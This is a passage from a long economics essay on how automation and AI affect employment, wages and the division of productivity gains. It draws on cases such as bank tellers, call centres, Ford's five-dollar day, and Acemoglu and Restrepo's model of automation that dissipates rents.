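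This history supports the objection that demand decides whether firms hire. Mill owners in 1830 hired because their customers still wanted much more cloth, and there is no reason to think they cared more about jobs than mill owners in 1990 did.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller, which he discussed in *Toil and Technology*, a 2015 article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. After American banks installed cash machines, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent as banks opened more of them. Together, these changes left about 93 per cent as many urban tellers as before. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling bank services.

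Cash machines were one reason banks opened new branches. Another was that American states and then Congress had loosened the rules on where they could open them, most notably in a 1994 law that let banks expand across state lines.

The expansion in teller jobs also ended. The number of tellers in the United States fell from well over half a million around 2010 to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers moved to banking on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phones gave customers less reason to visit them. Even so, a teller who started work in 1980 could have spent most of a career while the number of teller jobs held steady.

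### Call centres

Customer service is a good test of the rule because AI can already do much of the work. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls is fixed, and that a person costs $2 to $10 a call while an AI system will cost pennies. If so, the elasticity is close to zero and cheaper calls mean fewer jobs. The number of calls probably isn't quite fixed, because companies discourage them with long waits and hard-to-find phone numbers, and might stop doing so if calls were cheaper. But the increase would have to be large to keep everyone in work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, quotes the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs as saying that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. If the labour needed for each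 call fell by that much, the number of calls would have to rise by 33 to 100 per cent.

Call-centre employment has fallen slowly so far. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, finds that it is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak worldwide. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since the launch of ChatGPT they have stalled or fallen while the other jobs kept growing. This makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

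Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts the number of American customer service representatives at 2,753,000, down nearly 4 per cent from 2,859,000 in 2023. It also reports that 30 to 45 per cent of American contact-centre staff leave each year. An employer with that much turnover can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone.

The Philippines looks like an exception. In a 2026 Straits Times column, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, taking the total to 1.68 million. That category is broader than call centres, and the country may be gaining work that other countries are losing. AI may even help it win that work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between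 countries when language is less of a barrier. Fortune cites an earlier study in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent.

Punongbayan warns that demand for outsourced services might increase only slightly, in which case firms could handle the work with fewer people. He cites research in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15 per cent more customer problems per hour. An employer whose staff all improved by that much would need 15 per cent more problems to solve to keep the same headcount. The Philippine outsourcing industry grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025, and has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan regards the cut as partly a correction of an over-ambitious target, and points out that proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also slow hiring.

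### Software developers

Demand for software looks more like demand for cotton in 1830, because companies and individuals have many uses for software that nobody has yet found worth writing. If demand is that elastic, cheaper code should mean more developers. The evidence is mixed. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) finds that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to $148,000. But ADP Research, the research arm of a large payroll company, had found that there were fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which tracks job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, reported in November 2026 that demand for engineers had stalled.

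Official figures for the wider industry suggest that output is growing, but not fast enough to protect jobs. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that real output in the American information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing, rose 35 per cent between late 2022 and mid-2026, while payroll employment fell 10 per cent. Output per job therefore rose by half. If technology had caused all of that rise, and lower prices all the growth in sales, the effective elasticity of demand would be about 0.7. Neither assumption is safe. Some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and cutting surplus staff raises output per job without any new technology. Interest rates were also rising in 2022, well before AI agents could write much code.

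The averages hide a large difference by age. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses ADP payroll records and was last revised in July 2026, shows developer employment falling steeply among people aged 22 to 25, falling modestly among those slightly older and growing among the rest. Employment of customer service representatives follows much the same pattern. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the drop for young developers at 20 per cent, even though listings for software jobs are up 15 per cent. Listings may not reflect hiring, because AI makes it easy to post jobs that employers have little intention of filling.

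In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse the same payroll source across all occupations, following between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They find no widespread job losses. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 per cent after November 2022, against about 6 per cent for the whole sample. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap arose because employers hired fewer of them, and the falls are largest where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them instead of working with it.

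Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. Their sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than others. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use a national household survey and find no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

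If the age gap is real, demand alone can't explain it. People who buy software don't care whether a 24-year-old or a 45-year-old wrote it, so weak sales ought to affect both. Part of the reason may be that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge than experience. Two firms with the same customers could also meet the same demand with different people, one by training beginners and the other by relying on a few senior developers.

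### How much choice is left

Demand limits what a profitable firm can do, but it may still leave the firm plenty of room. With the tool and its ordinary demand curve, the repair shop earns its highest profit, $1,800 a day, from 200 repairs and 10 workers. It would earn $1,720 with either eight workers and 160 repairs or 12 workers and 240 repairs. The owner could therefore employ anywhere from eight to 12 workers and lose less than 5 per cent of the maximum profit. Profit changes little near its peak because the last few repairs bring in barely more than they cost. Cutting the staff to five, however, would reduce profit to $1,300.

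An owner who prefers a larger business and one who prefers a leaner one could thus differ by half in how many people they employ and still earn nearly the same profit. This depends on the shop having some control over its price. If rivals sold identical repairs at cost, the owner would have no spare profit to give up and would have to use the cheapest method. Firms in crowded markets therefore have much less choice than firms with loyal customers or few competitors.

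If the town needs only 100 repairs, keeping all 10 workers costs the owner $200 a day, or about 15 per cent of the $1,300 available from cutting jobs. Few owners would give that up year after year, but they can try to make keeping the workers more profitable. A guarantee that let customers trust the better repairs might raise the extra charge from $8 to $11, which would make use C more profitable than use A. Firms can also look for products that nobody sells yet. Bessen thinks AI could create new kinds of work by meeting needs that existing products don't. He adds that earlier forecasts of technological unemployment consistently failed to anticipate such products.

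Owners also don't know how many more repairs they could sell until they try cutting the price or offering something better. An owner who starts by dismissing five workers no longer has the staff to test this.

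## How a gain is divided among owners, workers, customers and toolmakers

When the repair shop kept its staff and did twice as many repairs, its owner received $1,300 of the $2,050 gain and the customers got the rest. That split depends on the assumptions that the shop had no close rival, its workers could earn only $150 a day elsewhere, and the toolmaker charged $200 a day. If any of these changed, money would move to someone else, even if the owner used the tool in the same way.

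### Competition among sellers

Suppose every repair shop in town buys the tool, dismisses half its staff and does as many repairs as before. A repair now costs each shop $17 instead of $25. One owner cuts the price from $30 to $28 to win customers, a rival cuts to $26, and prices keep falling until they reach $22, where every owner is back to the old profit of $500 a day. Each shop's customers now save the whole $800 a day that its owner briefly gained. The five workers dismissed from each shop still lose $250 between them. A shop that never bought the tool would lose $300 a day at the new price, so its owner would have to buy the tool or close.

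A patent, a trade secret, a trusted brand or a head start slows the passing of a gain from innovators to everyone else. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared American productivity growth between 1948 and 2001 with the profits that businesses earned above a normal return on their capital. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created. He estimated that they start with roughly 7 per cent of the gain, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as others copy them. At those rates, if an invention saves $100 a year, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $31 of the $1,000 saved over 10 years. Everyone else gets the rest. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimate to major industries and reached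 the same conclusion.

Nordhaus's average of 2 per cent is far below the 38 per cent of the surplus that went to firms' profits in the industry accounts for 1987 to 2011, partly because he counts only profit above the normal return and follows an innovation for as long as it remains useful. A year-by-year account captures the early period, when the innovator's share is largest. His data also stop in 2001, before today's biggest technology companies reached their present size. Even with an average of 2 per cent, a few firms could keep far more for decades.

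Nordhaus found that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the gains from their innovations. The other 98 per cent reaches people mainly as buyers, through prices that fall relative to wages. This doesn't mean that workers did well, because a weaver who loses a job to a power loom gets cheaper cloth like everybody else but no longer earns a wage from weaving.

### Workers who are costly to replace

Each repair worker produced twice as much with the tool, and none got a raise. If anybody can learn the tool in a morning, the owner can replace a worker who asks for $220 a day with someone willing to take $200. Suppose instead that learning it takes months, and that hiring and training a newcomer costs the shop the equivalent of $40 a day for as long as the newcomer stays. Each worker can then demand up to $40 a day more, and the owner would rather pay part of that than lose the worker. Workers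 who bargain together can demand still more, because if all 10 walk out, the owner loses the whole day's profit.

Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, measured how much of a new profit reaches workers. They used American tax records for firms applying for their first patent, typically with about 17 employees. Patent examiners initially approved some applications and rejected most. Among applications in the same technical field and year, the two groups of firms had looked alike beforehand, so later differences are probably due to the patent.

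Among the fifth of patent applications with the highest predicted value, initial approval raised surplus (pay plus operating profit) by about $12,400 per worker per year. Pay rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents of each extra dollar. People who already worked at the firm when it applied gained about $7,800 a year each, an 11 per cent raise equal to 61 cents for every extra dollar of surplus per worker. New hires' starting pay didn't change. The gains went mostly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Patents with a low predicted value had no detectable effect on firms or pay, as one would expect if the gains came from the patents.

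Kline and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of replacing people. By their estimate, losing an experienced employee costs one of these firms about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and the employee captures roughly 73 per cent of that cost as extra pay. A patent adds to what a firm can earn without making its staff easier to replace, but a tool that lets newcomers do an experienced worker's job lowers the replacement cost that got these employees their 61 cents. Some firms may choose a tool for that reason, as the next section discusses.

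How a gain is divided also depends on what other employers pay. *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* (London Business School, 2025) summarises a model in which an industry's least productive firms set its wage floor. When those firms automate, they can pay more, and the better firms have to raise wages too. If only the leading firms automate, they pull further ahead and keep the difference as profit. In the repair shop's town, the $150 a day that workers could earn elsewhere might be the wage at the most old-fashioned shop. If that shop bought the tool and used it to expand, all the town's repair workers would be better off, including those who had never used the tool.

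### When a job gains workers and loses pay

A tool's effect on how scarce a skill is can depend on which tasks it takes over as well as how many. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two jobs full of routine work that computers came to do. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from the accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving, which needs training. They took over the more skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, such as flagging items priced below the government support level, and left counting, stocking and weighing.

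| American clerks | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation. More people could do an inventory clerk's job once its hardest parts were gone, so more took it up and the wage fell. But fewer people could do what remained of an accounting clerk's job.

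To test this more widely without relying on their own judgement of each job, Autor and Thompson treated a task as expert if its official description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a particular field. They compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018 to see which it had lost and gained, and tracked pay and employment in 303 occupations. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to see relative pay fall and employment rise, while those that lost simple tasks tended to see the reverse. Separately, occupations with a net gain in tasks grew in both pay and employment.

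Limited demand might explain the accounting clerks' losses equally well. If businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, faster clerks would mean fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this, and they rule it out only by assuming in their model that demand for each occupation's output is elastic. Demand is a poorer explanation for the inventory clerks' falling pay. Online shopping surely increased the need for people to handle stock, which on its own should have raised their pay. Average pay covers whoever held the job in each year, so part of the fall reflects less experienced people coming in rather than a cut for those already there.

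A warehouse operator that tripled both its clerks and its shipments was like the taxi company that expanded with novice drivers. Its customers and owners probably gained, as did clerks whose alternatives were worse, but workers who had built careers on knowing the stock did not.

### What the toolmaker can charge

The toolmaker's fee can be anywhere from $50 a day, the cost of supplying the tool, to the $1,000 or $1,500 at which the shop would stop gaining from it. A maker with a patent and no rival can charge close to the maximum. If a second firm sells an equally good tool, the two will undercut each other until the fee approaches $50. The shop owner keeps that saving only if other repair shops don't get it too, because otherwise the price of a repair falls again. A gain therefore tends to pass from toolmaker to shop to customer until it reaches someone who faces little competition.

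### Ford's Model T and the five-dollar day

Between 1908 and 1916, customers, workers and owners all gained from the Ford Motor Company's growth. The Model T touring car cost $850 when it came out in 1908. In 1913 Ford's engineers built a moving assembly line at Highland Park, Michigan, and within months it had cut chassis assembly time from about 12½ hours to about an hour and a half. By August 1916 the car cost $360. The company sold about 168,000 cars in its 1913 financial year and 472,000 in 1916, and its profit rose from about $25 million to $60 million. Bessen estimated that demand for cars was extremely elastic then, so lowering the price increased both Ford's revenue and the number of workers it needed.

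In January 1914 Ford announced that it would pay $5 for an eight-hour day. Most of its workers had been getting about $2.34 for nine hours. Roughly half of the new pay was officially a share of profits. To get that share, a worker had to have been at Ford for six months and satisfy company inspectors who visited his home.

Selling cars to his own workers could not have paid for Henry Ford's wage increase, although the popular explanation is that he wanted them to be able to buy his cars. Ford had about 14,000 workers, and an extra $2.66 a day over 300 days comes to about $11 million a year. If all of them had bought a new car that year at about $500, the company would have taken in $7 million, before subtracting the cost of making the cars.

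Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), point to Ford's trouble keeping workers on its new line, which was monotonous and fast. In 1913 annual turnover was 370 per cent, so the company had to hire more than 50,000 people to keep about 14,000. After Ford introduced the five-dollar day, turnover fell to 54 per cent in 1914 and 16 per cent in 1915. Productivity and profits rose, and crowds queued for jobs at the gates. Economists call pay above the going rate an efficiency wage when the employer recovers the extra cost through lower turnover or greater effort. Henry Ford later described the five-dollar day as "one of the finest cost-cutting moves we ever made".

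Raff, writing alone in 1988, was less sure that turnover explained the raise. Most of the jobs took little training, so replacing workers wasn't expensive enough to justify doubling their pay. He thought the company was also paying to avoid strikes. Radical unionists had led a strike at another Detroit carmaker in 1913, and on a moving line a small group of workers can stop the whole plant. Either way, Ford raised pay because its workers could now hurt its profits by quitting or stopping work. Neither explanation requires that Ford's owner cared more about workers than his rivals did.

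The price cuts are more likely to reflect a real difference in objectives. In 1916 Henry Ford planned to stop paying special dividends, lower the price of the car from $440 to $360 and build a huge new plant. John and Horace Dodge, brothers who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Ford testified that the company had made too much money and should share the benefits with the public. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a special dividend of about $19 million, reasoning that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, but it refused to stop the expansion. But Ford may have wanted to cut off the Dodges' dividends, which they were using to build a rival car.

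### What happens when a business-school graduate takes over

The court's view of what a company is for later became standard teaching in business schools. Daron Acemoglu, Alex Xi He and Daniel le Maire used this in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2025) to test whether a manager's objectives affect who gets the money. They followed firms that appointed their first chief executive with a business degree, and compared them with similar firms that had never had one. Their data covered 1,300 such appointments at listed American companies and 2,366 at Danish firms, most of them private. Pay, employment, sales and investment had moved alike in both groups before the appointments.

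| After a business graduate takes over | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker, after five years | −6.2% | −2.6% |
| Labour share, after five years | −5 points | −3.4 points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Sales, employment, investment | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The pay figures are relative to the comparison firms. Most workers' pay still rose in dollars or kroner, but more slowly. More workers also left, particularly the better paid. Shareholders received higher dividends and buybacks, and the new chief executives earned 2.5 per cent more than their counterparts in America and 9.7 per cent more in Denmark. Customers apparently got nothing, since a firm that passed its saving on in lower prices would be expected to sell more, and these firms didn't.

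In a second test, of what managers did with a windfall, Acemoglu, He and le Maire identified Danish exporters whose foreign markets happened to grow, for instance because German buyers wanted more of a product the firm already sold there. Firms run by managers with and without business degrees increased their sales, jobs and investment about equally. A 10 per cent rise in value added per worker came with a 1.7 per cent rise in hourly pay where the manager had no business degree, but no change in pay under business graduates. When exports fell, neither kind of manager cut wages.

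Firms choose their managers, so a board that already meant to hold down pay might have picked someone who would do it. Acemoglu, He and le Maire therefore looked separately at appointments that followed the death or retirement of the previous manager, and found similar results. But there were only 14 deaths, and a board still decides whom to hire when someone retires. They also used the number of business graduates among a company's outside directors, which strongly predicts the choice of successor but doesn't predict any change in pay beforehand, and the results held up again.

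Monica Langella, an economist who discussed a draft at a conference, asked what the firms were doing, given that they cut nobody's wage. Langella (2023), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, suggested that they might be hiring cheaper people or promoting fewer. The later version partly answers her question. In America, workers who stayed earned 8.4 per cent less after five years than their counterparts elsewhere, and new recruits had similar earnings and education to the people who had left. Slower promotion remains a possible explanation. She also asked whether it was worrying that one statistical method, based on neighbouring firms' hiring of business graduates, gave noticeably larger effects than the others, as it still does in the later version.

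Business school may not be the cause, because people who choose a business degree may care less about sharing profits to begin with. In a 2022 version of the study, Acemoglu, He and le Maire used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree to argue that the education itself was responsible. The 2025 version leaves this question to a companion paper. There is good evidence that managers with business degrees pay workers less, but much weaker evidence that business school made them do so. The evidence is also weaker for the American labour share than for American pay, because the labour share may already have been falling at these firms. Pay didn't recover when someone without a business degree replaced a manager who had one.

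Even with these reservations, this is the most direct evidence that the people in charge can shift money between workers and owners when nothing else about the business has changed. It isn't evidence about automation, though. Danish firms under business graduates bought no more robots than before, kept employment level and produced the same things, so these managers were not making more cost-cutting use of technology as defined here. They paid workers less than they would otherwise have earned, which an owner can also do under an excellence-maximising use. Tholen and Westwood call productivity growth "zero-sum" when owners capture the gain and "positive-sum" when workers share it, and the managers study suggests that this division should be considered separately from how a tool is used.

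If the effects hold for unlisted American firms too, the spread of business graduates explains about a fifth of the fall in the American labour share since the 1980s, and about 7 per cent of Denmark's more recent fall.

### AI in customer support and in Danish workplaces

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Novices and weaker agents improved most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work dipped a little.

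For staff on an hourly wage, a 15 per cent rise in output lowers the labour cost of each resolved problem by 13 per cent, and that saving goes first to the employer. The employer also saved on recruitment because fewer agents quit. Customers got quicker help and were more polite. Agents may have found the job more pleasant, since fewer left, but the study does not estimate the effect on their pay. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company in this position could raise wages, shorten hours, take on more work or cut staff, and that results from a single firm can't show which of these will be typical.

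The assistant had learned partly from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it passed their methods on to colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether such workers should be paid for this. The problem resembles that of the inventory clerks, because the software gave anyone who used it knowledge that had set the best agents apart.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours. The surveys, carried out in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations where chatbots looked useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Their earnings and recorded hours hardly differed from those of comparable workers, and the data ruled out average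 effects larger than 1 per cent. Between 3 and 7 per cent of the time saved translated into higher pay.

Suppose a worker who costs an employer $5,000 a month uses an AI subscription to save 3 per cent of their time, worth $150. The subscription costs $20 a month, the price of the standard ChatGPT plan since 2023. The AI company gets that $20, the worker gets between $5 and $10 in extra pay, and about $120 is left. The employer gains this if the worker spends the saved time on useful work, but nobody does if the time goes into longer meetings. Some of it may instead go to the worker as a less hurried day, which payroll records would not show.

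The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, and employers usually review pay only once a year. Larger time savings may lead to larger raises later. But most of the surveyed workers hadn't gained the kind of bargaining power that Ford's workers had in 1913. A chatbot is easy to learn, so if a worker leaves, a replacement with the same subscription can do nearly the same work.

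### What AI suppliers charge and keep

Competition among AI companies has quickly pushed down the price of a given level of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The newest models cost far more, and customers use more of them as they improve, so total spending has kept growing. But a supplier that raises its price for a year-old capability soon loses customers to a rival, or to a model that anyone can download and run.

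The companies that build AI models have had large revenue but not large profits. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to press reports that September. The chipmaker Nvidia reported a net profit of $73 billion on sales of $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It had few serious competitors for the chips that AI companies needed, so it kept 56% of its sales as profit, and much of what businesses and investors paid to AI companies went to Nvidia.

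Model makers could capture a larger share of the gain. Marciniak notes that a company that already owns data centres, a cloud service and popular office software can reserve scarce chips for itself and build its AI into products customers already use. Switching then becomes expensive, and the supplier can charge closer to what the tool is worth to the buyer. Cheaper and downloadable models work against this, but they still run on the same chips and often on the same few companies' servers.

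### The labour share in 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that the US labour share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then a record low, while corporate profits reached a record high of 14.9 per cent of GDP. The labour share also fell in Denmark's corporate sector, where unions are much stronger, from 69 per cent in 1999 to 65 per cent in 2014.

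Very little of this can be the result of AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity growth behind the American figures came mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, investment in equipment and job cuts at companies that overhired during the pandemic. In the second quarter, output rose 1.7 per cent while hours worked rose 0.3 per cent. Pay rose 2.6 per cent, but after inflation it was flat or slightly lower. Daco sees no reason for the labour share to stop falling at 50 per cent while a small number of firms keep collecting the gains.

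He compares the present with the 1990s, when a few technology companies also gained first. Cheap software then spread to other businesses, and wages rose afterwards. But much of the spending in this boom goes to hardware that America imports. Net imports of the large computers that run AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. Part of the gain from those machines goes to their foreign makers.

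## Automation that targets jobs paid above the going rate

Experienced employees at firms with valuable patents captured 61 cents of each extra dollar because they were expensive to replace. That extra pay also gives employers a reason to replace them with machines. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model what happens when many employers do this and estimate the cost to the United States. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in May 2026.

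### A machine that costs less than the wage and more than the worker

Suppose a factory worker earns $135 a day and could earn $100 elsewhere, so $35 of the wage is rent. A machine can do the same job for $120 a day. The owner buys it and gains $15 a day. The worker moves to the $100 job and loses $35 a day. Together, they are $20 a day worse off.

That $20 is lost output. Each day, building and running the machine uses up $120 worth of steel, electricity and other people's work, which could have made something else. The replaced worker produces $100 a day in the next job, and the factory's output stays the same.

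| Cost of the machine per day | Owner | Worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | 0 (doesn't buy) | 0 | 0 |
| $120 | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| $100 | +35 | −35 | 0 |
| $60 | +75 | −35 | +40 |

The owner will buy any machine that costs less than $135, but output rises only if the machine costs less than $100. The so-so version of the repair tool cost $950 a day, or $190 for each worker it replaced. That was less than the $200 those workers earned but more than the $150 they could have earned elsewhere, so the owner would buy the tool even though it would not raise output.

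This happens because the wage overstates what the country gives up by keeping the worker in the factory. The owner needn't dislike workers or misjudge the machine. Some managers also want to weaken unions, but the theory doesn't depend on that.

### Why the worker can't keep the job by taking less

A pay cut to $119 would be better for both sides. The owner would save $16 instead of $15, and the worker would lose $16 instead of $35. The theory therefore needs a reason why they don't make this deal.

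One reason some jobs pay above the going rate is the efficiency wage, which may also explain Ford's five-dollar day. Suppose a worker who slacks off can earn $35 on the side, and the owner catches and fires half of those who do it. At a wage of $135, a slacker ends up with $170 if not caught and $100 if fired, or $135 on average, so the owner has to pay at least that much to make honest work equally attractive. At $119, slacking would bring in $127 on average, so the owner has no reason to believe a promise to work hard for that wage.

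Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a bargaining version, in which the owner pays to set up a position before hiring anyone. The worker can then demand a share of the return, because the owner can't get the money back. National union contracts and licensing rules can also keep pay above the going rate.

Too few people hold jobs paid above the going rate, even before automation. The owner hires until the last worker adds $135 of output a day, while the same person would add only $100 elsewhere, so moving one more person into the factory would raise national output by $35 a day. If the owner used new technology to hire more of these workers, the country would gain more than the firm's accounts show. Automating their jobs moves people to work where they add less. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that better machines for tasks already automated, and better tools for people who keep their tasks, don't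 directly have this side effect.

### The condition for inefficient automation

For a group of similar workers, automating a task is inefficient when

w·μₓ/ψ > 1/(q·ψₖ) > w·μ/ψ

Here w is what the group's members earn in jobs that pay no rent, μₓ is the ratio of pay in this task to w, and μ is the average of that ratio over all the group's tasks. A worker completes ψ units of the task a day, while a machine completes ψₖ units and costs 1/q a day. The left-hand side is the cost of a unit at the wage the firm pays, the middle is the cost of a unit done by machine, and the right-hand side is the value of what the worker would otherwise produce. If worker and machine each complete one unit a day, the factory's figures are 135 > 120 > 100.

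The right-hand side uses the group's average pay because a displaced worker may find another job that also pays some rent. It also assumes that the worker finds a new job immediately, so the theory leaves out the cost of being unemployed.

Firms will also tend to automate the jobs with the most rent first. If the $120 machine could equally well replace a second worker who earns $110, the owner would keep that worker, even if both workers would produce $100 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove this tendency assuming that the jobs engineers can automate are unrelated to rents. The pattern could disappear if inventions were much more likely to automate low-rent jobs.

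### American wages from 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and estimated what share of its tasks each group had lost to automation. To do this, they estimated how far robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had lowered the labour share in each of 49 industries, then divided that loss among the groups according to how much routine work each had done there in 1980. Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks. Those in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent.

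A group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another saw its average wage fall by about 20 per cent relative to the other's. For each 10 points, wages fell by about 16 per cent among the lowest-paid 40 per cent of a group, but by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The larger losses continued to about the 95th percentile, while losses at the 99th were about the same as at the bottom. These percentiles rank workers within their own group, so someone at the 80th may be a well-paid machinist without a degree.

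The theory predicts this shape. The lowest-paid members of a group earn no rent, so they lose only because demand for the whole group's labour has fallen. Higher-paid members also lose the jobs that paid rent, except at the very top, where there are some jobs no machine can do. The exposed groups fell behind the others while pay within them became more equal, whereas economists usually expect technology to widen pay gaps both within and between groups.

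Acemoglu and Restrepo used the extra losses above the 30th percentile to estimate how much rent the automated jobs had paid. They also checked whether exposed groups had moved out of jobs that appeared to pay high rents by four other measures.

| Evidence | Pay above the alternative | After adjusting for job quality |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wage losses above the 30th percentile | 37% | 28% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% | 37% |
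| Pay cuts people took after losing a job | 20% | 19% |
| How rarely people quit for another job | 28% | – |
| How rarely people quit into unemployment | 45% | – |

The central estimate is that displaced workers had earned 35 per cent more than they could get elsewhere, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 58 per cent.

Automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between the groups. Lost rents account for 10 percentage points of this, and lower demand for exposed workers accounts for the other 42. The effect of lower demand spreads because displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs and push down those groups' wages, while the loss of rents stays with the displaced group. Automation cut the real wages of men without a degree by an estimated 8 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent if they had lost no rents. Their actual wages fell by 6.5 per cent.

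*Study*, an article by Dizikes (2026) for MIT News, attributes about a fifth of the whole rise in income inequality to lost rents, but the paper's figure is a fifth of automation's contribution and excludes inequality among people in the same group. The estimates have also changed since Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023) presented an earlier draft, in which automation explained 60 per cent of the change in the wage structure and lost rents explained 16 per cent.

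### How lost rents cancel the productivity gain

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity (output relative to all labour, machines and other inputs) by 3 per cent between 1980 and 2016, but that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

They assume that automating a job saves 30 per cent of its cost. For the factory worker on $135, the machine costs $94.50 and saves $40.50. The worker loses $35 in rent, so the net gain is $5.50, and the lost rent cancels 86 per cent of the saving. In their full model, which adds the knock-on effects between groups and industries, the share is 90 per cent.

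Of each dollar firms saved through automation, about 10 cents was new value and 90 cents had been workers' pay above the going rate. This doesn't mean that 90 per cent of automation was wasteful. A machine at $94.50 is cheaper than the $100 the worker would produce elsewhere, so the typical purchase was efficient, though only just.

The lower figure of 60 per cent comes from assuming a rent of 20 per cent instead of 35. Acemoglu and Restrepo also try a rent of 50 per cent, which the published range leaves out. In that case the lost rents exceed the savings, and automation lowers productivity by about half a per cent.

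The assumed saving matters as much as the rent. The 30 per cent figure comes from studies of industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to software and every other kind of automation because they lack separate figures for them. Repeating the factory calculation with other values gives the following figures for the share of the saving that is cancelled.

| Rent | Machine saves 20% | Machine saves 30% | Machine saves 50% |
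|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 33% |
| 35% | 130% | 86% | 52% |
| 50% | 167% | 111% | 67% |

If software typically halved the cost of a task, nearly half of the productivity gain could have remained even at the central estimate of rent. The finding that lost rents cancelled a substantial part of the gain is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 90 per cent.

On the central estimates, automation raised total factor productivity by only 0.3 per cent over 36 years, out of total growth of roughly a third. It raised average real wages by 0.5 per cent, but would have raised them by 4.5 per cent without the loss of rents. It raised GDP by 14 per cent but consumption by less than half a per cent, because most of the extra output went into making the machines.

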